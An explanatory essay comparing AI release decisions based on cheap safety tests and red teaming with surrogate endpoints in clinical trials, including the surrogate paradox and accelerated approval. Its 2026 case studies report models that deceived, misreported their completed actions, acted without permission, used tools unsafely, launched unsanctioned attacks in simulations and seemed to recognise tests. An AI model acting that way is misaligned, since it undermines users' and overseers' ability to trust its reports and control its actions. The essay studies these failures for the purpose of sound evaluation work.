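# Cheap safety tests and AI release decisions: judging proxies by regret when red-teaming budgets are limited

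## What is decided when an AI model is released, and on what evidence?

A release decision is an AI developer's choice about who may use a newly trained model, from when, and under what conditions. Most of these models are large language models, like those behind ChatGPT. They answer questions, write software, and increasingly work as agents, carrying out tasks by operating other programs. The developer can't observe in advance what a model will do when millions of people use it, so it runs tests and decides based on the results. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they judge a drug by a blood test, which they call a surrogate endpoint, instead of waiting to see whether patients who take the drug live longer. They have argued for decades about when to trust surrogate endpoints.

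### The choices, and the outcome that matters

A developer can simply release the model to everyone. It can also release the model with safeguards, such as misuse classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. It can release in stages, first to its own staff or a few customers and then more widely. It can also delay the release to test and repair the model, or abandon the model.

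Companies can combine several measures before releasing a model. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, an unreleased model, had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also said that it would eventually release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), published three days later. It released GPT-6 Astra in September.

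Some releases are easier to undo than others. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, but it cannot recall copies of a model after publishing its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight release to review "high-risk areas". Its research head, Aidan Clark, said the bar was high because "this one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

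The decision-maker cares about the outcome, meaning both the harm and the benefit that the model causes once people use it. A model that helps defenders find software flaws may also help attackers find them. Much of the outcome becomes known late, and some of it never does. People who follow bad medical advice from a chatbot seldom report it, and a criminal who writes malware with a model has good reason to hide it. Even when the harm is visible, it can be hard to tell whether the same person would have caused it with an older model. A model that the developer held back has no record of use, so any estimate of the benefit it might have brought is a guess.

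### Cheap measurements that stand in for the outcome

A proxy is a cheap measurement that a decision-maker uses in place of the outcome. For AI models, decision-makers rely mostly on five types.

| Proxy | How a developer makes it | What it yields |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt benchmark | Researchers write a list of prompts once, with a scoring rule, and put the same list to every model. | The share of prompts on which the model fails |
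| Automated attack success rate | A program, often another language model, writes and rewrites prompts to draw out forbidden behaviour. | The share of attacks that succeed |
| Judge-model score | A second model reads each answer and grades it against written instructions, in place of a human reader. | An average grade, or a count of bad answers |
| Prompts that caused trouble before | Staff collect prompts from past incidents, complaints and earlier tests, and rerun them on the new model. | The number of old faults that persist or return |
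| Small user trial | The developer gives the new model to a small group of users and compares their ratings and complaints with those for the old one. | A difference in ratings or complaint rates |

These types of test overlap in practice. An automated attack usually needs a judge model to identify which attempts succeeded, so the judge's errors become errors in the measured attack success rate. Once someone has written the prompts or the program, repeating any of these tests takes little more than computing, which makes them attractive to a developer that wants a number for each of many candidate versions of a model.

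Each kind of evidence also has its own limits in predicting what happens after release. A fixed list of test prompts becomes less useful once developers train on it or on similar prompts. Old faults are a poor guide to new ones, and a trial with a thousand users may miss a harm that occurs in one conversation in a million. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that tests of single agents cannot always predict how agents behave together, because the size of the group can change the result.

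### Red teaming and what limits it

In red teaming, people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully before it is released. A human tester picks a harm, such as help with breaking into a company's network, and asks for it in disguised form. The tester reads the reply, changes the wording or splits the request into innocent-looking pieces, and tries again, perhaps dozens of times. To test an agent, the tester builds a mock setting, such as a company with files and email accounts, and assigns a task that the agent can finish faster by ignoring an instruction. If something goes wrong, the tester records how it happened and how bad it would have been outside the test. A clean result is a test run that produces no harmful output.

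Red teaming comes closer to real misuse than a benchmark does, but its result is still a proxy. Red teamers attack on purpose and most users do not, so the share of attacks that succeed may be far higher than the share of conversations that go wrong. Red teaming may also miss faults that appear in ordinary use but that no attacker thought of.

Expert time is the most obvious limit. It takes a biologist to tell whether an answer about a pathogen would help anyone make it, and a security specialist to tell whether attack code would work. Such people are few, and safety work as a whole draws on the same technical staff as model building. In the months before November 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, moved dozens of technical staff to alignment (making a model act as people intend), security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. *Anthropic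 hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was at that point moving more than 100 others. It has also brought in outside evaluators, including the nonprofit METR, with access like that of employees.

Computing power is the second limit on testing. A test of an agent may run for hours, and the tester has to repeat it because a model does not act the same way each time it is given the same task. The computers running these tests could otherwise train the next model or serve customers.

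Time also limits testing. Rivals keep releasing models, and whenever the developer retrains its own model to fix a fault, the earlier results describe a version that it won't release. To take modest hypothetical figures, ten testers who each make 20 serious attempts a day for three working weeks produce 3,000 attempts. A model that receives 100 million requests a day gets that many in under three seconds.

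### False release, false hold and regret

A decision rule, such as "release if the failure rate is below 1%", turns evidence into an action. Companies put parts of their rules in writing and revise them. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023, and three new versions took effect between late April and early July 2026. Frequent revision may well improve such a policy, but it also makes it harder to judge afterwards how good the decisions made under any one version were.

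A rule based on proxies can lead to a false release, where the developer releases a model it should have held, or a false hold, where it holds a model it should have released. What the developer should have done depends on the expected outcome, with all harms and benefits weighed together, so a reckless release that happens to end well is still a false release. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, describes a similar pair of dangers for the technology as a whole. Humanity forgoes the benefits of AI if it isn't built, "while building it too fast is reckless".

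Counting mistakes is not enough, because some are far worse than others. Regret, as used in decision theory, measures how much worse. It is the average loss from following one's current rule instead of the best rule available to someone who knew the expected outcome of each action.

Suppose a commuter can drive to work through the town or around it. The outcome is the length of the journey, the proxy is the queue at the first traffic light, and the rule is to go around the town if the queue is longer than ten cars. If this rule picks the slower road on 10 of 100 mornings and each mistake adds 12 minutes, the commuter loses 120 minutes in total, so the regret is 1.2 minutes per morning. Now suppose the rule picks the slower road on 30 mornings, but only when the two roads take nearly the same time, so that each mistake adds one minute. The regret falls to 0.3 minutes per morning, a quarter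 of what it was, even though the proxy is wrong three times as often. If a lorry overturns without warning after the commuter has chosen, the delay adds nothing to the regret in either case, because knowing the expected times would not have helped.

A release decision has the same parts as a driver's choice of route, but the developer has much worse information. It decides from limited safety tests, and if it holds the model back, it never learns what would have happened after release.

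### Two decisions of 2026

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), which cites a Wall Street Journal report. The model was expected to be a large improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*, 2026). On September 28, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the company had cancelled the release because the model fell short of OpenAI's standards on alignment tests.

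In tests, the model was more prone to deception than its predecessor and went further beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task. *消息称 OpenAI 取消发布 AI 模型 GPT‑6.1 Astra* (杨, 2026, in Chinese), the most detailed summary of the interview, describes a model that sometimes misreported which actions it had completed, carried on with tasks without the user's permission, and in some cases tried to use outside tools and services even where that was unsafe. These faults bear directly on the feature that made the model attractive, because the less a person supervises an agent, the more they rely on it to stay within its task and report accurately what it did.

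Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision but objects that a private company should not make it, given the money at stake in having the best model on the market. In the terms above, a false hold immediately costs the developer sales, whereas much of the harm from a false release falls on other people.

The test results make the cancellation look prudent but don't settle whether it was right. Baronchelli, who supports the cancellation, says that the published information "does not tell us how likely this particular model was to cause harm". The risk of releasing GPT-6.1 Astra also has to be compared with the risk from GPT-6 Astra, which customers went on using. On the day the news broke, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models had. Its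 methods included fake identities and malicious code. It often appeared to recognise that it was in a simulation, so it might act differently elsewhere.

OpenAI said at the time that it would build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, the product of the first and broadest stage of training, while it worked on the faults. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, another expert the Science Media Centre consulted, warns that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may not remove the cause. Barez asks for evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests. Without it, a better score could come from a safer model or from one that has only learned to pass the tests.

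Anthropic's announcement of November 30 concerned an earlier stage. Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to secure the model's weights against theft and improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the delay. Amodei described it as a way "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The company's shares closed 15.9% higher that day. But neither its lead over rivals nor its share price is the outcome in the sense used above, which is what happens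 to the people who use the model and to those whom its use affects.

Some coverage confused this delay with a separate decision about releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) applies the six weeks to a model's public release, but it also quotes Amodei discussing releases separately. He says that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

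These decisions were based on different kinds of evidence. OpenAI's was based on poor test results for a finished model, and Anthropic's release pause on a shortfall in the safeguards around its models. The six-week delay could not be based on tests of the model because training had not begun. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.

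## What makes a substitute outcome valid in a clinical trial?

In a clinical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to a new treatment or a comparison, such as an older drug or a placebo, and compare outcomes between the two groups, or arms. For a serious disease, the outcome that matters most is usually death. Deaths may be rare or many years away, so researchers often compare the arms on a surrogate endpoint, or surrogate, instead, such as cholesterol or tumour size.

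A substitute outcome can make a trial much shorter. In early HER2-positive breast cancer, a type that responds to drugs against the HER2 protein, it takes about 13 years for 20% of patients to die, but only about six for 20% to have a recurrence or die (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022, *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*). A trial that counts recurrences as well as deaths can therefore produce results in about half the time. A trial also needs fewer patients when the events it counts are more frequent, which sometimes determines whether anyone can afford to run it. In other cases, a substitute is useful because measuring the outcome itself would be invasive or uncomfortable.

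A surrogate is useful in a trial only if the treatment that does better on the surrogate also does better on the outcome it replaces. It isn't enough for the two to be correlated across patients, as high cholesterol is with heart attacks and tumour shrinkage is with longer survival.

### Prentice's definition

Some statisticians in the 1980s accepted a substitute if it was "sufficiently well correlated" with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter definition, under which a measurement is a surrogate if a test of the null hypothesis for the surrogate is also a valid test of the null hypothesis for the outcome. The null hypothesis is the assumption that a treatment has no effect, and researchers reject it when the trial's groups differ by more than chance would easily explain.

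The definition covers only whether a treatment has an effect. Prentice considered also requiring information about the size of the effect, but thought a qualitative link would be much easier to apply. A surrogate can therefore meet the definition and still leave a doctor unsure whether a drug saves one life in ten or one in a thousand.

Prentice also gave operational criteria, which researchers can examine in data. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, restated them for a yes-or-no outcome. Write Z for the treatment arm, S for the surrogate and Y = 1 for death. The two main conditions are:

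- P(Y = 1 | S, Z) = P(Y = 1 | S). Patients with the same surrogate value have the same death rate in both arms. This is the central condition: once the surrogate is known, the outcome is independent of treatment.
- P(Y = 1 | S) ≠ P(Y = 1). The death rate differs between patients with different surrogate values.

To see why these matter, note that the death rate in an arm is an average of the death rates at each surrogate value, weighted by the share of patients who have that value:

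P(Y = 1 | Z) = Σₛ P(Y = 1 | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

Under the central condition, patients with the same surrogate value have the same death rate in both arms. The treatment can change the overall death rate only by changing the share of patients at each value, so a treatment with no effect on the surrogate has no effect on deaths. Inferring an effect on deaths from an effect on the surrogate also requires the second condition. If every surrogate value carried the same risk, a treatment could move patients from one value to another without saving anybody.

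Prentice added a restriction to rule out changes in the surrogate whose effects on the outcome cancel exactly. Suppose patients with a good, middling or poor surrogate marker have death rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, and a drug moves equal numbers from middling to good and from middling to poor. The drug has affected the marker, but the average death rate stays the same. Prentice expected such cases to be unusual, but researchers still need to know how risk depends on the surrogate to rule them out.

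### A worked example

In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 patients in each arm, the treatment raises the share of patients with a good marker from 30% to 60%.

| Arm | Marker | Patients | Death rate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Good | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Control | Poor | 700 | 30% | 210 |
| Treated | Good | 600 | 10% | 60 |
| Treated | Poor | 400 | 30% | 120 |

Deaths fall from 240 to 180, or from 24% to 18%. The death rates at each marker level are the same in both arms, so the central condition holds and the whole benefit comes through the marker. The treatment gives 300 more patients a good marker, and patients with a good marker have a death rate 20 percentage points lower, so 60 deaths are avoided (20% of 300).

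Now suppose the drug also damages the heart, which adds two percentage points to the death rate at both marker levels. The treated arm then has 72 deaths among patients with a good marker and 128 among the rest, or 20% in all. The drug still helps, but its benefit is a third smaller, and the marker results are unchanged. If the heart damage added six points instead of two, it would cancel the benefit entirely, and any more would mean that the drug improves the marker but increases deaths, which is called the surrogate paradox.

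In all these versions, patients with a good marker die much less often than patients with a poor one, so the correlation between marker and survival doesn't reveal the heart damage. A researcher could find the damage only by comparing death rates between the trial arms among patients with the same marker level, which requires the mortality data the surrogate was meant to replace.

Whether the central condition holds depends on which treatments the trial compares. Prentice points out that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease in a trial of two blood pressure drugs, but is unlikely to do so in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Tumour shrinkage fails as a surrogate if one treatment has life-threatening side effects that the other lacks.

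The condition is hard to meet even when the surrogate is close to the outcome. Prentice discusses "advanced breast cancer" as a surrogate for death from breast cancer in trials of mammography. The definition of advanced cancer has to meet two conflicting requirements. It must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out carry almost no risk of death, and narrow enough that women diagnosed with advanced cancer die at the same rate whether or not they were screened.

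Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that meet the definition. In the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, the programme changed blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol but did not produce the expected difference in deaths from coronary heart disease. Prentice suggests that lowering a risk factor may take a long time to help and may never fully undo the earlier damage. Buyse (2011), in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures*, thinks the definition may have made researchers too pessimistic about surrogates. That seems fair, since the definition excludes surrogates that capture most of an effect but not all of it, and these could still be useful.

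### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman and colleagues offered a way to give partial credit. They estimate the treatment's effect on the outcome twice, once as it stands and once after adjusting for the surrogate, which amounts to comparing patients with the same surrogate value. The proportion explained is

1 − (adjusted effect ÷ unadjusted effect)

In the invented trial without heart damage, the treatment effect is a fall of six percentage points before adjusting for the marker and zero after, so the marker accounts for 100% of the benefit.

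They tried the method on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol. After an average of 7.4 years, 8.8% of the placebo group and 6.9% of the treated group had suffered a heart attack or died of coronary heart disease. Adjusting for cholesterol levels at one year shrank the drug's estimated effect from −0.261 to −0.131 on a logarithmic scale. Cholesterol therefore explained about 50% of the effect, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 7% to 591%.

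This interval is so wide that it is almost useless. The drug's total effect was only a little more than twice its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance may have shifted an estimate, and dividing by an uncertain number magnifies the uncertainty. Freedman and colleagues recommend an effect of at least four standard errors. Even then, in the cases they calculated, a trial of a surrogate that truly explains the whole effect has at best a 92% chance of showing that it explains more than half. The chance of showing that it explains more than three quarters is 25%. Few trials have effects that clear, and those that do have already shown whether their own treatments work, so the surrogate could save time only in later trials.

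The measure also isn't a true proportion, because it can exceed 100%, and more data cannot fix this. In the invented trial with two points of heart damage, the drug lowers deaths by four points overall but raises them by two points among patients with the same marker. The formula gives 1 − (2 ÷ −4), or 150%. A reader who took this high value as reassurance would miss the drug's harm.

### Principal surrogates

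A deeper problem is that patients with the same marker value may not be comparable across the two arms. Random assignment makes the arms alike at the start of the trial, but the marker is measured after the treatment has had time to change it. In the invented trial, the 300 control patients with a good marker reached it without the drug. The 600 in the treated arm include many who needed the drug to reach it and who may have been sicker to begin with. A difference in deaths between these groups, or the absence of one, reflects both the drug's effect and differences between the patients.

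In 2002 Frangakis and Rubin proposed grouping patients by the pair of marker values each would have with and without the treatment. Treatment cannot change which group a patient belongs to, so comparisons within a group are fair. Gilbert and Hudgens explain in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints* that, under the resulting definition, a marker is a principal surrogate if the treatment has no average effect on the outcome among patients whose marker it does not change. They call this property causal necessity. They would also require causal sufficiency, meaning that a large enough effect on the marker always brings some effect on the outcome.

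To see what the definition adds, suppose the drug in the invented trial makes nobody's marker worse. The patients then fall into three groups, and the table gives two possible sets of death rates for these groups under treatment.

| Marker without drug | Marker with drug | Share of patients | Deaths without drug | Deaths with drug, if causal necessity holds | Deaths with drug, if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
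| Good | Good | 30% | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Poor | Good | 30% | 30% | 10% | 5% |
| Poor | Poor | 40% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Both possibilities produce the same trial results. In the treated arm, patients with a good marker die at an average rate of 10%, and 18% of all patients die. Prentice's central condition holds in both. But in the last column the drug raises the death rate by half among patients whose marker would have been good without it, and a doctor who knew this would not give it to them. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017) construct a similar population in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*. Prentice's condition holds there and the treatment helps on average, but it makes the outcome worse for 23.5% of people.

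The example also shows why principal surrogacy is hard to use. Each patient either receives the drug or doesn't, so nobody observes both marker values, and researchers can't tell the last two columns apart without adding assumptions. The task is easier in an HIV vaccine trial. People who receive a placebo have almost no HIV-specific immune response, so one of the two values is known. Gilbert and Hudgens predict the other, the response that placebo recipients would have had to the vaccine, from a measurement taken before the trial. They assume that this measurement is otherwise unrelated to the risk of infection, which may not be true.

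A marker can meet the principal surrogate criterion without being a good predictor of the treatment's effect on the outcome. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, cite counter-examples by Pearl and Bareinboim in which one surrogate meets the criterion but is useless for prediction, and another reliably predicts the effect but fails the criterion.

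### Correlation across patients and across trials

Marc Buyse, Geert Molenberghs and colleagues took a more practical approach in 2000. They examined how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate had predicted its effect on the outcome across many trials, instead of trying to establish how the treatment works within a single trial.

Validating a surrogate requires two separate measures of association. Patient-level association is the link between surrogate and outcome among individuals, such as whether patients whose tumours disappear live longer. Trial-level association is the link between a treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome, such as whether treatments that make more tumours disappear also extend survival more. To measure trial-level association, researchers estimate both effects in each randomised trial, plot each trial as a point, and fit a line. R², which ranges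 from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for.

A substitute outcome can predict which patients will do better without predicting how much a treatment will help. When patients with breast cancer take drugs before surgery, the tissue removed sometimes shows no remaining cancer, which doctors call a pathological complete response. Buyse and colleagues describe an analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients. Patients with a complete response had a hazard ratio of 0.44 for recurrence and similar events, meaning these events occurred at less than half the rate seen in other patients. Yet the trial-level R² was only 0.03 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25), so the amount by which a treatment raised the rate of complete response barely predicted how much it would delay recurrence.

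Disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, was a far better surrogate in HER2-positive breast cancer. Across eight trials with 21,480 patients, its patient-level correlation with overall survival was 0.90. The trial-level R² was 0.85 after the analysts excluded one outlying trial. Both surrogates would have looked strong on patient-level evidence alone.

Direct effects of treatment, like the heart damage above, are one reason for such a gap. Another is that some patients have milder disease, which responds more easily and kills more slowly, so tumour response and survival are correlated among patients even if making the tumour disappear does nothing for survival. Buyse and colleagues think the most important reason may be that doctors change treatment after seeing the surrogate. If a tumour has not disappeared, they may give stronger treatment after surgery.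 The arm with fewer complete responses then receives more of this extra treatment, and survival in the two arms may even out.

### The surrogate threshold effect

Even with a high trial-level R², such as 0.85, a researcher with a new drug needs to know how large its effect on the surrogate must be to predict a nonzero effect on the outcome. The smallest effect on the surrogate that allows this prediction is called the surrogate threshold effect. Researchers estimate it by drawing 95% prediction limits around the fitted line and seeing where the limit crosses zero effect on the outcome.

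Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2008), in *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer*, calculated this threshold for early and advanced cancer. In ten trials of early cancer, with 10,255 patients, the threshold was a hazard ratio of 0.93 for disease-free survival, so a treatment that cuts the risk of recurrence or death by at least 7% should also improve overall survival. In ten trials of advanced cancer, with 3,089 patients, the surrogate was progression-free survival (the time until the disease worsens or the patient dies), and the threshold was 0.86.

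The whole confidence interval from a new trial has to lie below the threshold. Suppose that a new drug for advanced cancer has a hazard ratio of 0.80 for progression-free survival, with a confidence interval from 0.72 to 0.89. The fitted line predicts a hazard ratio of about 0.86 for death, which would be a worthwhile benefit. But the upper end of the interval, 0.89, is above the threshold, so the trial does not support a confident prediction that the drug extends life.

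The threshold can also depend heavily on a few trials. One trial of advanced cancer, with only 150 patients, showed extreme benefits on both measures. Without it, the correlation between treatment effects fell from 0.99 to 0.74 and the threshold moved from 0.86 to 0.77. The researchers found no fault that would justify leaving it out. The number and variety of trials limit the precision, so even thousands of patients help little if they come from only ten trials.

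Associations across trials can also weaken as medicine changes. In advanced colorectal cancer, the trial-level R² for progression-free survival was 0.98 in an analysis of ten trials from a time when patients had few further treatments available. In a later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients, it was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues relate the difference to the active treatments that became available after progression. The association may also not hold for a drug that works in a new way, because its side effects and the other ways it affects the outcome may differ from those of older drugs.

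### What data can check

The conditions differ a great deal in how far evidence can settle them.

| Condition | Evidence that bears on it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate predicts the outcome across patients | Any group of patients with both measurements | Whether changing the surrogate would change the outcome |
| At a given surrogate value, deaths do not depend on treatment | A randomised trial with both measurements | Small differences that the trial cannot detect, and differences between the patients compared |
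| Treatment has no effect on the outcome where it has no effect on the surrogate | None directly, because each patient has only one of the two marker values | The condition itself, without further assumptions |
| Effects on the surrogate predicted effects on the outcome in past trials | Many randomised trials with both measurements | The strength of the association, when trials are few |
| The same association holds for a new treatment | Outcome data for that treatment | Everything, until those data arrive |

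Data can refute Prentice's central condition more easily than they can confirm it. The condition fails if death rates at the same marker value clearly differ between arms, but the lack of a clear difference may only mean that the trial was too small. The cholestyramine results, for example, were consistent with cholesterol explaining all of the effect or hardly any of it. Prentice therefore expected researchers to need biological arguments as well. According to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, agencies that decide which treatments a health system should pay for put the most weight on trial-level association, followed by patient-level association and then biological plausibility.

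### Accelerated approval and its record

Regulators often have to act before evidence of this quality exists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can give a drug regular approval based on a surrogate it considers validated. Since 1992 it has also been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions, based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial fails, or the company never completes it, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

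The FDA publishes a table of more than 200 surrogates that it has accepted or would accept, but the table does not rate the evidence for each. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* argues that the table should include such ratings. The memo cites a review of 15 FDA validation studies of cancer surrogates, only one of which found a strong correlation with overall survival. It also cites the 2021 accelerated approval of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which was based on the drug's effect on a protein called beta-amyloid. The FDA's own statistical reviewers had found no association between changes in the protein and the clinical results of the main trials.

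Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) studied cancer drugs with accelerated approval. Of the 46 with more than five years of follow-up, 26 had not shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, according to Oncology Nursing News' *Less than half of recently approved cancer drugs show a clinical benefit*. The other 20 (43%) had improved survival or quality of life. Seven of the 46 still had trials under way, according to OncLive, so a drug that had not shown a benefit had not necessarily failed.

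The FDA nevertheless converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, at least nine more than had shown such a benefit. One reason is that confirmatory trials can also use surrogates, as they did for more than half of accelerated approvals, according to *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025). The second surrogate can be better than the first, but if neither has a strong trial-level association with survival, the confirmatory trial provides weaker evidence of a survival benefit than its name suggests.

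Companies withdrew 22% of the 46 from the market. For drugs without a benefit, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years over the approvals of 2013 to 2017, according to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). Congress has also given the FDA more authority to act quickly, Medical Xpress (2024) reports. A slow confirmatory trial may be a sign that a drug has less benefit. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, a cohort study of 102 approvals that the FDA later converted to full approval, found that the most beneficial drugs tended to complete their trials soonest.

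Naci and colleagues also estimated what patients gained from early access. They studied 90 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020, and about 179,000 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older adults, who took the drugs during the early-access period. About 17% received a drug for a use that later lost its approval, and 45% received one that had been shown to extend survival. Early access added an estimated 76,000 years of life and cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion. Three of the 90 approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, accounted for 68% of those years. A regulator that refused every surrogate would have avoided many disappointing approvals but also delayed these three.

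## How can an action improve the proxy and worsen the outcome?

A drug approved for its effect on a surrogate end point can leave patients worse off. Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named this the surrogate paradox and defined it precisely in *Criteria for surrogate end points*.

Their definition uses average causal effects (ACE). An average causal effect is the difference that changing one thing makes to another, averaged over everyone. Write T for the treatment, S for the surrogate and Y for the outcome, with higher values better for both S and Y. The paradox occurs when all of the following hold:

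- The treatment improves the surrogate: ACE(T → S) > 0.
- Improving the surrogate improves the outcome: ACE(S → Y) > 0.
- The treatment worsens the outcome: ACE(T → Y) < 0.

The middle condition is causal, meaning that more patients would do well if doctors could give everyone a good surrogate value. Researchers can rarely run that experiment, so some use a looser version. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026), for example, requires only a correlation, in which patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes.

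In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 patients in each arm, the treatment raises the share of patients with a good marker from 30% to 60%, as in the earlier examples, but this drug is more toxic.

| Arm | Marker | Patients | Death rate | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Good | 300 | 10% | 30 |
| Control | Poor | 700 | 30% | 210 |
| Treated | Good | 600 | 20% | 120 |
| Treated | Poor | 400 | 40% | 160 |

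Deaths rise from 240 to 280, or from 24% to 28%. Better markers prevent 60 deaths, as before, but the drug also raises everyone's risk of death by ten percentage points, which causes 100 deaths. The marker still predicts survival in both arms, and pooling them gives death rates of 17% with a good marker and 34% with a poor one.

### How the paradox arises

In *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates* (2013), the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele describes three ways the paradox can arise. The toxic drug is an example of the simplest, a direct effect, in which the treatment changes the outcome without acting through the surrogate.

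An action can also improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome through confounding, where another factor influences both. Suppose a hospital uses "walks without a frame" as its marker of recovery. Of 1,000 patients, 500 are sturdy and walk unaided, and 5% of them die. The other 500 are frail and use a frame, and 20% of them die. The hospital takes the frames away from 250 of the frail patients, whose death rate rises to 30% because they fall more often. The share of patients walking unaided rises from 50% to 75%, and deaths rise from 125 to 150. Patients who walk unaided still die less often than those with frames (13% against 20%), because most of them are sturdy. Walking unaided was a sign of good health, but making frail patients do it does them no good, so this case meets only the looser version of the definition.

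The remaining route is the least obvious. The treatment may improve the surrogate in one group of people while the surrogate matters to the outcome in another. Chen and colleagues constructed an example about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, and Yin and colleagues reproduce its numbers, which are hypothetical:

| Share of patients | Beats suppressed without drug | Beats suppressed with drug | Survival if beats persist | Survival if beats are suppressed |
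|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2% | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| 30% | 98% | 79% | 0% | 98% |

The drug almost always produces suppression in the larger group, but nearly all of those patients would have survived anyway. In the smaller group, survival depends entirely on suppression, and the drug makes suppression less likely. Overall survival therefore falls from 97.4% to 92.5%, even though on average the drug raises the suppression rate by 62 percentage points and suppression raises survival by 30. Multiplying these two effects predicts a gain of about 19 points, which would be correct if patients did not differ in this hidden way.

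The drug in this example has no side effects. It affects survival only by changing whether the beats are suppressed, so testing it for toxicity would not reveal the danger.

### What would rule it out

A surrogate is consistent if it cannot produce the paradox, meaning that a treatment that improves the surrogate does not worsen the outcome on average. Consistency concerns only the direction of the effect, so a treatment that greatly improves a consistent surrogate may still do very little for patients.

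*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* takes a set of conditions from Parast and colleagues (2024) that together guarantee the right direction:

- Within each arm, patients with better surrogate values do at least as well on the outcome.
- For any cut-off on the surrogate, at least as large a share of treated patients as of control patients is above it.
- At every surrogate value, treated patients do at least as well as control patients.

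These conditions are enough because we can split the treatment's effect into two steps, neither of which can lower average survival. First, patients move to better surrogate values, while each value keeps its survival rate from the control arm. Then the treated arm's survival rates, which are at least as high at every value, replace the control arm's.

The toxic drug violates the last condition because, among patients with a good marker, 80% survive with the drug and 90% without it. The heartbeat drug also violates it, although it has no direct effect. Among patients whose irregular beats persist, about 10% survive with the drug and 97% without it, because most patients whose irregular beats persist on the drug belong to the group that cannot survive unless those beats are suppressed.

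This last condition is also the hardest to verify because, as with Prentice's central condition, checking it requires outcome data from treated patients. For a new treatment, the researcher has to assume that the condition carries over from older ones. VanderWeele's own conditions are also hard to verify, because they require similar orderings to hold within every group defined by the unmeasured factors that affect both surrogate and outcome.

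Yin and colleagues therefore looked for a test that needs less information. It uses surrogate data from the new trial, surrogate and outcome data from earlier patients who received the control treatment, and an estimate of how much the surrogate affects the outcome. Assuming that the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome, they calculate the range of treatment effects consistent with this information. If the whole range is above zero, the paradox is impossible. In practice, a positive effect of the surrogate on the outcome isn't enough, because that effect has to exceed a threshold.

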